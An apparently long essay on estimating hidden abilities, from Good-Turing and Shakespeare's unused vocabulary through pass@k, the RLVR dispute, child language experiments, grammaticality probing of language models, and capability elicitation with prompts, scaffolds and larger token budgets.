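Length cannot explain all the failures. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", keeping the same people in the same order, GPT-4.1's score across all sizes fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of these questions, although yes was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning switched off, handled an invented comparison ("more zorbic than") well but scored only 54.6% on reworded questions about an invented direction ("vorpward of"), even though the prompt explained how the direction and its opposite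 were related. The model may have been unable to apply a rule it had just read, or it may have needed to work through the problem before answering. Repeating the questions with reasoning switched on would help distinguish these explanations.

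## Estimating what a larger sample would show

The obvious estimate of a form's frequency is its count divided by the number of words in the recording, which gives zero for any form that does not occur. Gale and Sampson call this a large drawback, because a sample from a population with many rare forms will miss quite a few of them. The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common one particular missing form can be. While breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the combined frequency of all the missing forms.

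### The chance of something new

The number of words that occur exactly once in a recording gives an estimate of the chance that the child's next word will be new. Suppose the recording contains N words, counting repetitions, and each is written on a card. If the cards are shuffled and turned over one at a time, the last card shows a new word only if that word occurs once in the whole recording. If n₁ words occur once, the chance of this is n₁/N. The child's next word after the recording is in almost the same position as the last card, so the chance that it is new is also about n₁/N.

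The algebra gives the same result. If a word has probability p, the chance that it does not appear in N words but is the next one is p(1 − p)^N. The chance that it appears exactly once in N words is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). Dividing this by N gives p(1 − p)^(N − 1), which differs from the first expression only by a factor of 1 − p, and that is close to 1 for a rare word. Summing the first expression over all words gives the chance that the next word is new, and summing the second gives the expected value of n₁/N.

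The items can also be combinations of words. If a girl produces 200 phrases with "a" or "the", and 80 of them occur only once, there is about a 40% chance that her next such phrase will be one that isn't already on the tape. We can't tell from the estimate which phrase it will be, or whether she will put it together herself or repeat it from memory.

In *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, Good and Toulmin consider a language teacher who wants to know how often students with a given vocabulary will need a dictionary. They estimate that the 2,048 different nouns in a sample from an essay by the historian Macaulay would account for 87.3% of his noun use. A student who had learned all of them would still need a dictionary for about one noun in eight when reading Macaulay.

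### Shakespeare's unused words

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but did not use. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are distinct, counting "girl" and "girls" as two. He used 14,376 of these once, 4,343 twice and 2,292 three times. The chance that the next word he wrote would have been new is therefore 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%.

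At that rate, a second body of work as long as the first would add 14,376 new words. But the rate would fall, because some of the new words would turn up again. To allow for this, Efron and Thisted used the same Poisson model as Tomasello and Stahl. A word with an expected count of λ in the existing works is absent from them with probability e^(−λ), and it appears in new works t times as long with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which equals the series λt − (λt)²/2 + (λt)³/6 − …

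Multiplying the two gives the probability that the word is absent from the old works and present in the new ones. The first term becomes t × λe^(−λ), which is t times the chance that the word occurs exactly once in the old works. The second becomes t² times the chance that it occurs exactly twice, and so on. Efron and Thisted could therefore add up over all words and use the actual counts, without knowing λ for any of them:

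expected new words = n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

For t = 1, this is 14,376 − 4,343 + 2,292 − 1,463 + …, which comes to 11,430, with a standard error of 178.

The formula breaks down when t is larger than 1. At t = 2 the first six terms are 28,752, −17,372, 18,336, −23,408, 33,376 and −53,568, and they keep growing. The sixth term is the number of words used exactly six times, multiplied by 64, so a small chance difference in that number changes the estimate by thousands. Statisticians can reduce these swings by giving the later terms less weight, but the estimate may then be systematically too high or too low.

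Efron and Thisted therefore also calculated the smallest and largest numbers of new words that were reasonably compatible with the counts.

| Length of new works, compared with the existing ones | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 times | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 5 times | 29,898 | 45,865 |
| 10 times | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 times | 35,530 | 167,454 |
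| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

They concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words he never used, for a total vocabulary of more than 66,000. A stricter allowance for chance lowers the minimum number of unused words to about 31,000. The counts set no maximum, because he could have known a huge number of extremely rare words. If he had known another million words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in his works, we would expect only about one to appear.

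A model that fits the counts closely doesn't solve this problem. Efron and Thisted tried a formula devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which predicted that Shakespeare would use 4,305 words twice, very near the actual 4,343. It fitted the rest of the counts equally well, but it implies that he knew infinitely many words. Other models fitted the same counts and predicted far fewer new words in a long text.

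The calculation also assumes that the existing works are typical of the new ones. Efron and Thisted warn that it would not apply if the new works were all business letters. If Shakespeare knew a legal term he would never have used in a play or a poem, the estimate leaves it out. This makes 35,000 a safer minimum for the number of words he knew, but a worse guide to what he would have written in another setting. An estimate from recordings of a child at play would cover only what she would say in more play of the same kind. It would probably be too low even for that, because a rare word she repeats within one game does not count towards n₁.

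### Theorems that a model has not mentioned

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used the same idea to estimate how much language models know. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical websites, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem came up. From these counts they estimated how many theorems not yet seen would appear in a further sample 100 times as large.

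GPT-3.5 named more different theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but GPT-4o had a higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064) because its ratio of rarely named to often named theorems was higher. Llama 3 70B had the highest estimated total, 1,706, of which it named 1,432. Seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total of theorems, although models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, according to the study's summary.

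Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the part they used. But their published totals extrapolate to 100 times the sample. Efron and Thisted's minimum and maximum estimates were far apart at ten times the sample.

Li and colleagues chose 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at about 80. Their formula always levels off, because it uses only the first few counts and weights them so that the total approaches a fixed number as t grows. The plateau therefore isn't evidence that the models had run out of theorems. With nine counts, the same formula would predict about 61,000 new words from Shakespeare even if he had gone on writing forever.

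The totals also depend on the prompt. Both the observed and the estimated numbers rose when Li and colleagues gave clearer instructions and asked for longer lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems and had an estimated total of 201, while a three-billion-parameter version of Llama named 1,035. This is probably because Claude kept returning to the same famous theorems, much as other models kept comparing time to a river, and not because it knew so many fewer. The estimate covers only what repeating the same request would produce, and a request for theorems about knots might produce many others. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

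### At least one correct answer

Evaluators also sample repeatedly to find out whether a model can solve a particular problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems and checked its programs with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to succeed.

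An evaluator could estimate pass@10 by sampling ten answers, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to sample a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers with no correct answer. If two out of 100 answers are correct, the formula gives 2% at k = 1 and 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%, at k = 10. The evaluator then averages the results over all problems. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 18% at k = 10 in this example and is too low on average.

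This calculation is much safer than the one for Shakespeare's vocabulary because it uses a large sample to predict a smaller one. But it can't predict the results of more than n attempts. If none of 256 answers is correct, the model may still have about a 1% chance of success on each attempt.

A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. An improved version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts, with tests used to identify the programs that worked. When the researchers instead submitted only the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, not much more than the 37.7% it solved with a single attempt.

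Guessing can also produce a high score. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time at k = 1, but has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer at k = 10. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solved all of them by this measure.

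Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems on which at least a certain share of a model's answers are correct. With a threshold of 20%, a model guessing evenly among 30 values would score close to zero. The threshold also distinguishes a model that gets every problem right half the time from one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at a threshold of 80% the first scores zero and the second scores 50%. A high threshold measures reliability, so it may miss an ability worth knowing about if a model solves a hard problem without guessing but only once in 50 attempts.

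### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful answers more likely. RLVR clearly raises the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

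Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, began the dispute by comparing trained models with their base models, meaning the same models before this training. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems that were not used in training:

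| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model eventually solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model find solutions more efficiently but added no fundamentally new reasoning, and even narrowed what the model could solve. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model did better than its base model at every k they tested, so pass@k can reveal a gain.

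The narrowing did not occur in every case. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same competition problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. One trained model also solved a programming problem that its base model had not.

Some critics think the base models were guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

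Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more answers by using another AI model to judge the reasoning. They compared a larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a trained version, and counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. It had little or no advantage on three other mathematics benchmarks, perhaps because two were too easy and the third contained a lot of physics. The judge model had only eight billion parameters and sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each answer and checked some verdicts by hand.

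Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics, and guessing can't explain it there because a program has to pass a series of tests. But Wen and colleagues point out that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another trained model, reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting advantage on a programming benchmark.

A falling pass@256 can also hide real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, it is already almost certain to succeed within 256. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model favour a few familiar solutions, which can reduce its success on other problems. Most standard training is on problems the model can already solve in this way. Between the fifth and twentieth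 passes through the training problems, their model's average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance must account for some of these changes. A model with a constant 0.2% chance of solving a problem has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Chen and colleagues analysed this sampling noise and also ran a more direct test, training a model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight. With no successes to reinforce, the training could only make its wrong answers less likely. Its pass@256 still rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

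They turned this into a training method that concentrates on such problems. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. The method avoided the usual losses, but there is little evidence that it added much. All these experiments used models of about seven billion parameters and a single set of training problems.

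Part of the improvement at k = 1 may have nothing to do with reasoning. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxes contained the right answer, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of its apparent errors had been correct answers in the wrong place, so training probably helps partly by teaching a model where to put its answer.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities by making simple steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but it can now do something it almost never did before. Here the two sides may agree about what happened and disagree only about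 whether to call it a new ability.

Whether training can go further probably depends on what the base model can already do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already has a reasonable chance of producing the right kind of answer. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training mostly sharpens existing abilities but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's competence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at several values from 1 to 256, because scores can rise at one end of that range while falling at the other.

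Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured link with reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. It presents them as abilities that training created, although the link may have existed earlier and been too weak to detect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final outputs rather than their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be correct, because a model could develop new features for organising a solution without changing how it represents its arithmetic errors.

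## Tests that remove the choice

Statistical methods can estimate how many forms are missing from a recording, but not whether a particular two-year-old could say "the ball". To find out, a researcher can create a situation in which "the ball" is the natural thing to say, instead of waiting for one to come up. The researcher can also test whether the child recognises or understands the form, which doesn't require her to say it.

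### New words

In a 1958 study, Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a picture of an imaginary animal and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two of the animals and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ___". The word "two" requires a plural, so a child who knows the rule has no other correct form to choose. A child who answers "wugs" can't be repeating it from memory, because Berko made the word up.

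About nine out of ten children gave "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug". For the familiar word "glass", 91% gave the plural "glasses", but only 36% gave "tasses" for the invented word "tass". Many had evidently memorised "glasses" without learning when to add the longer ending. A recording of their speech would have hidden this gap, because "glasses" would have counted as a correct plural.

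Researchers have since given language models a wug test. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that the number of people who speak a language predicted the models' scores better than the complexity of its grammar did. This may be because larger communities produce more training text.

In 1993 Michael Tomasello and Raquel Olguin used the method with children between 20 and 26 months old, the age at which the determiner dispute begins. They taught the children invented names for objects, then encouraged them to use the names in new kinds of sentences and with new endings. They found evidence that the children already had a productive category of noun.

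To get from "a wug" to "the wug", a child needs a category of noun and the knowledge that "the" can go where "a" goes. The most direct test would be to introduce a toy only as "a wug" and then give her a reason to say "the wug". The experimenter controls everything she hears about wugs, so nobody would have to guess at unrecorded input. But she could still succeed by putting any new noun into a memorised frame such as "where's the ___", so the experimenter would have to elicit "the wug" in several different sentences.

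### Elicited production

Crain and Thornton use games to draw out sentences that children rarely say unprompted. English speakers can shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you wanna kiss?" but not in "Who do you wanna kiss you?" If a child never says the second sentence, she may know it is wrong, or she may never ask that kind of question. Even if she does ask it, she might say "want to" out of habit, since that is always correct.

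In an experiment Thornton reported in 1990, a child learned that a toy rat could choose which of three characters would take a walk. The experimenter then told her to ask the rat who he wanted. This naturally led to the question "Who do you want to take a walk?", which the experimenter never said aloud. Children aged about three to five used "wanna" 59% of the time in questions that allow it and 4% of the time in questions that don't. Because they liked the short form where it was allowed, its near absence from the other questions is much more informative.

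Stories can do the same for determiners. Transcripts rarely show whether a child and her listener have the same ball in mind, but an experimenter who makes up the story knows what both of them know. In the 1970s Michael Maratsos told three- and four-year-olds about a man who met an animal, or who was only hoping to find one, then asked them who came running up to him. The natural answer is "the lion" if the man has already met one, and "a lion" if he has only been looking for one. The children mostly made this distinction, but they were older than the two-year-olds in the dispute, who might not follow such a story.

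### Imitation and comprehension

Two-year-olds can usually repeat a short sentence, and their mistakes are informative. In 1990 LouAnn Gerken, Barbara Landau and Robert Remez asked children of this age to repeat sentences such as "Pete pushes the car" and versions with nonsense syllables, such as "Pete push-o na car". The children were more likely to repeat "car" after "the" than after "na", but they left out "the" itself more often than "na".

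So a child who says "push car" may well have heard the determiner and used it to find the noun. "Na" was similar to the determiner in sound and stress, so if children left out determiners only because they are short and quiet, they should have dropped "na" just as often. The experiment is good evidence that children can leave out "the" even when they know it. It doesn't show whether they connected "the" with "a", because they could have known "the" only as a familiar sound that comes before the names of things.

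Comprehension tests remove the need to speak. Susan Gelman and Marjorie Taylor (1984) tested children whose average age was about two years and seven months. They showed each child two toy animals and two block-like toys, called one animal either "a zav" or "zav", and then asked the child to put "a zav" or "zav" in a basket. Children who had heard "a zav" chose the named animal and the other, similar animal about equally often. Those who had heard "zav" mostly chose the named animal, as if that were its name.

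These children understood that "a" changes what a new word refers to, which they could not have learned by memorising "a ball" as a single unit. In 1974 Nancy Katz, Erica Baker and John Macnamara had reported a similar result for girls of only 17 months, in a less carefully controlled experiment. But both studies compared a determiner with no determiner, so nobody knows whether "the zav", or even "na zav", would have had the same effect as "a zav".

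An experiment with German infants comes closer to testing what overlap scores are meant to measure. In 2004 Barbara Höhle and colleagues played infants aged 14 to 16 months an invented word after "ein" ("a"). The infants then heard passages that used the word either as a noun, with a different determiner such as "das" ("the"), or as a verb. They listened longer to the verb passages, which suggests these sounded new to them. Other infants, who had first heard the word after the pronoun "sie", showed no preference.

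If infants had learned only that this word follows "ein", both kinds of passage should have surprised them equally. The result therefore suggests that infants link one determiner with others before they can say them. However, the passages also differed somewhat in rhythm and intonation, which may have helped the infants. A constructivist can also accept an early link between determiners as something infants learned from the speech around them, since the experiment tests when children have the category, not how they acquired it.

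### What a test can get wrong

In a test, the experimenter chooses what the child has to do, but the result can still depend on more than the child's competence. A child asked to put the zav in the basket may fail because she would rather play with the blocks. She may also succeed for the wrong reason, especially if the experimenter asks her whether a sentence sounds right, because young children often say yes to please an adult.

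Suppose a girl says yes to 90% of correct sentences and 60% of incorrect ones. If a researcher tested her only on correct sentences, she would score 90%. With equal numbers of both kinds, she would score 65%, the average of 90% on the correct sentences and 40% on the incorrect ones. Neither score describes her well. She says yes far too often, but her rate of saying yes is 30 percentage points higher for correct sentences than for incorrect ones, which shows that she can partly tell them apart.

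Understanding or recognising a form may also take less knowledge than producing it, just as most people can recognise a face they couldn't draw. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith made this point about two-year-olds who look at the right film but don't use the same pattern in their own sentences. The infants in Höhle's experiment only had to listen, so their success is weaker evidence of what they will be able to say than a child's saying "wugs" is of the ability to form plurals.

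Meylan and colleagues raise a different objection to Tomasello and Olguin's experiment. They argue that it doesn't establish how far abstract categories guide children's everyday speech. A tourist may be able to work out a new sentence in a language class and still rely on memorised phrases in a shop. This is a good reason not to replace recordings with tests, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim that a child has the category, since one well-controlled success would be enough to establish that. A child could pass every test and still have a low overlap score because she seldom uses what she knows.

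### Asking a model or comparing probabilities

Like Hu and Frank, researchers can ask a language model which sentences are grammatical or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. A model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. Researchers usually compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

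*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested six models, the most advanced of which were versions of GPT-3.5, both by comparing the probabilities they assigned to sentences and by asking them questions. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking. The models that did better than chance when asked improved further when they were shown both sentences at once and had to choose between them. Models' answers also matched their probabilities less well when the question was less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

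These were early models, and Hu and Levy gave them no examples of the task. But asking recent models can also give unstable results. *M-GATE* (2026) tested recent models on grammar questions chosen to be hard, in many languages, and ran each set three times. A model's best and worst scores in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice as much as chance would explain. Researchers often have to ask, because companies restrict access to their models' probabilities. OpenAI, for example, removed much of this access for one model.

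### The dispute over 80 sentences

In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They reported that the models tended to answer yes and failed to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by pairing each sentence with a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in all or nearly all of the pairs, except those with one clause nested inside another. People had judged only 47% of the nested sentences correctly. The more an original sentence's probability exceeded its counterpart's, the more likely people had been to accept it.

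They also questioned the answer key. Dentella and her colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted it. That probably reflects real variation among English speakers rather than lapses of attention.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that applying different standards to people and models leads to overestimating what AI can do. This is a fair objection to the paired comparison, because the human participants had judged one sentence at a time. But the original study had also applied different standards, since people pressed one of two keys while the models wrote free answers that the researchers then coded. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but one. Two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better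 than the people, even when scored with the disputed answer key. This test didn't use pairs, so it answers the objection for those two models.

Leivada and colleagues have also argued that if probability reveals grammar, there should be some threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there need not be. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message and on how likely they are to express it without an error. In simplified form:

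- probability of the correct sentence ≈ P(message) × P(no error)
- probability of the incorrect sentence ≈ P(message) × P(this error)

The two sentences in a minimal pair express nearly the same message, so comparing their probabilities isolates the effect of the error. A comparison of unrelated sentences also reflects how often people express each message. Suppose people express a common message once in a million sentences and a rare one once in a billion, and make a particular error 1% of the time. The incorrect version of the common message will then occur once in 100 million sentences, about ten times as often as the correct version of the rare one, even though the correct version of each message is 99 times as likely as the incorrect one.

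In the experiments, models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. When sentences were not paired, a grammatical one scored higher than an ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. The theory explains why a model may know the grammar even when no score threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It doesn't show that a model could judge a single sentence, as people can, so researchers who want to compare models with people on that task still have to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical.

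### False beliefs in models that cannot answer questions

Comparing probabilities is especially useful for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used this method to give 17 models, including some base models, the false-belief test. This is a standard test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken.

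In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. The first character should believe the object is in the new place if she sees the move, and in the old place if she is away. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each place as the next word after either "she thinks the book is in the" or "she goes to get the book from the". They balanced the order in which the stories mentioned the places, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last place mentioned.

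These are the results for two base versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data did not contain the stories:

| What the character believes | Wording | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old place (false belief) | "thinks" | 94% | 98% |
| The old place (false belief) | "goes to get" | 54% | 83% |
| The new place (true belief) | "thinks" | 19% | 35% |
| The new place (true belief) | "goes to get" | 90% | 75% |

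When the wording included "thinks", the smaller model usually favoured the old place whether or not the character had seen the move. Its average over both kinds of story was 56%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing. A researcher who used only false-belief stories with that wording would have concluded that the model was excellent at the task.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate the word "thinks" with false beliefs. People often say "she thinks" when they believe she is wrong, and "she knows" when they believe she is right. To test this, the researchers isolated the difference that "thinks" made to the internal activity of an instruction-tuned version with 7 billion parameters. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it processed stories without the word made it better at false beliefs and worse at true ones.

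When a test compares probabilities, the model doesn't have to understand a question, but it can still use a shortcut. The true-belief stories, like the incorrect sentences in a grammar test, catch a model that gives the same answer to everything. With "goes to get", the larger model averaged 79%, so it kept track of what the character had seen in many of the stories. The word "thinks" hid some of this ability, and also made the model seem to have it where it didn't.

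### Preferences that never reach the output

Suppose a model asked about grammar gives "yes" a probability of 90% for a correct sentence and 60% for an incorrect one. If it always outputs the more probable answer, it will say yes to both, and its answers won't reveal the difference. The girl's answers did reveal a difference over many questions, because she said yes to 90% of the correct sentences and 60% of the incorrect ones.

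Hu and Levy propose that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and that its answers to prompts are performance. They contrast this with the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 argument that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources don't help it recover from a mistake as they would a person. That reason no longer holds for models that can reason before answering. GPT-5.4, for example, answered questions about people in a line far better with reasoning switched on.

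But prompted answers seem to be more than a blurred view of the same knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models by prompting them and by comparing the probabilities they gave to sentences. The models were accurate by both methods but often made different errors. Agreement between the methods was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, two methods that each got 10 of 100 pairs wrong would have only about three of those errors in common. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when asked, while smaller ones did better by probability. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about language is real but distinct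 from the knowledge it uses to produce language.

Whether a hidden preference counts as competence should depend partly on how likely the model is to produce either option. If it is 20 times as likely to continue "Every child" with "has" as with "have", those probabilities describe its ordinary behaviour exactly, without the sampling error of a recording. But if it assigns a probability of one in a million to the right answer to a puzzle and one in ten million to a wrong answer, it will almost never produce either. That preference is more like an infant's longer look than a spoken sentence. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it would count as an ability only if the model reliably gave the right answer under some conditions.

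Some knowledge may not show in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell ordinary English sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe was more accurate than the model's probabilities on English grammar benchmarks, but less accurate at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. This suggests that it detected something specific to grammar. In Dutch, which the probe had not been trained on, it was better than the probabilities at ranking unpaired sentences but worse on minimal pairs.

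Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe to find a similar distinction inside 25 models. The probe averages a model's internal activity for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and uses the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. A probe fitted to one kind of grammatical error could often detect others, and plausibility and similar properties did not fully explain its success.

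A probe can find information that the model never uses, as van Duijn and colleagues warn. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could alter the activity that the probe reads, as in the Othello experiment, and see whether the model starts to write "Every child have".

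## Capability elicitation and the validity of AI evaluations

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most the model could do, which may be far more than it did in one test. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming tasks with the prompt, tools and token limit that one evaluator chose, and another evaluator gets 50% from the same model by choosing better ones. The 30% is then a lower bound on the model's capability, and the elicitation gap (the difference between measured performance and capability) is at least 20 percentage points. Nobody knows the full gap, because an even better setup may exist.

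A score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes are genuine. Lucky guesses, memorised test questions and the search for a better setup can all raise it above what the model can do. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 59% on average, by luck alone. To avoid this, the evaluator has to choose the prompt with one set of questions and report the score on another.

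### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Improving the prompt is the easiest way to elicit a capability. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 solved 10% of a set of school arithmetic problems when asked directly, and 41% when they added "Let's think step by step". Worked examples take a little more effort and computation, since somebody has to write them and the model has to process them every time. In Lampinen's experiment, a short prompt was enough for language models to outperform people on nested clauses.

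The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes more elaborate methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can give a model a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other. They can also build a scaffold, a program that runs the model repeatedly and controls when it plans, acts or checks its work. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues compared the benefits of such methods with those of increasing training computation. Most methods improved a model more than a fivefold increase would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

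A single model's score on a single benchmark can vary widely with the amount of elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

Starace then tested five newer models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. The other two made the model write a plan first. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. This figure excludes attempts affected by a software bug, which mainly affected the planning scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the difference is 14 points. The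 simple loop also had different web tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, gained the most from planning on the harder questions. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only four to six points across the three scaffolds. This may overstate the effect, because the best of three scores will usually beat the worst by a few points by chance, even when the scaffolds are equally good.

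More engineering does not always improve a model's measured performance. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both products are meant for working alongside a person, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering more help even though there was no user.

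### More computation per answer

Until late 2025, evaluators could usually cap the length of an attempt without much effect on the results, because models soon lost track of the task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with the models released in November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the main expense is repeating attempts across many tasks.

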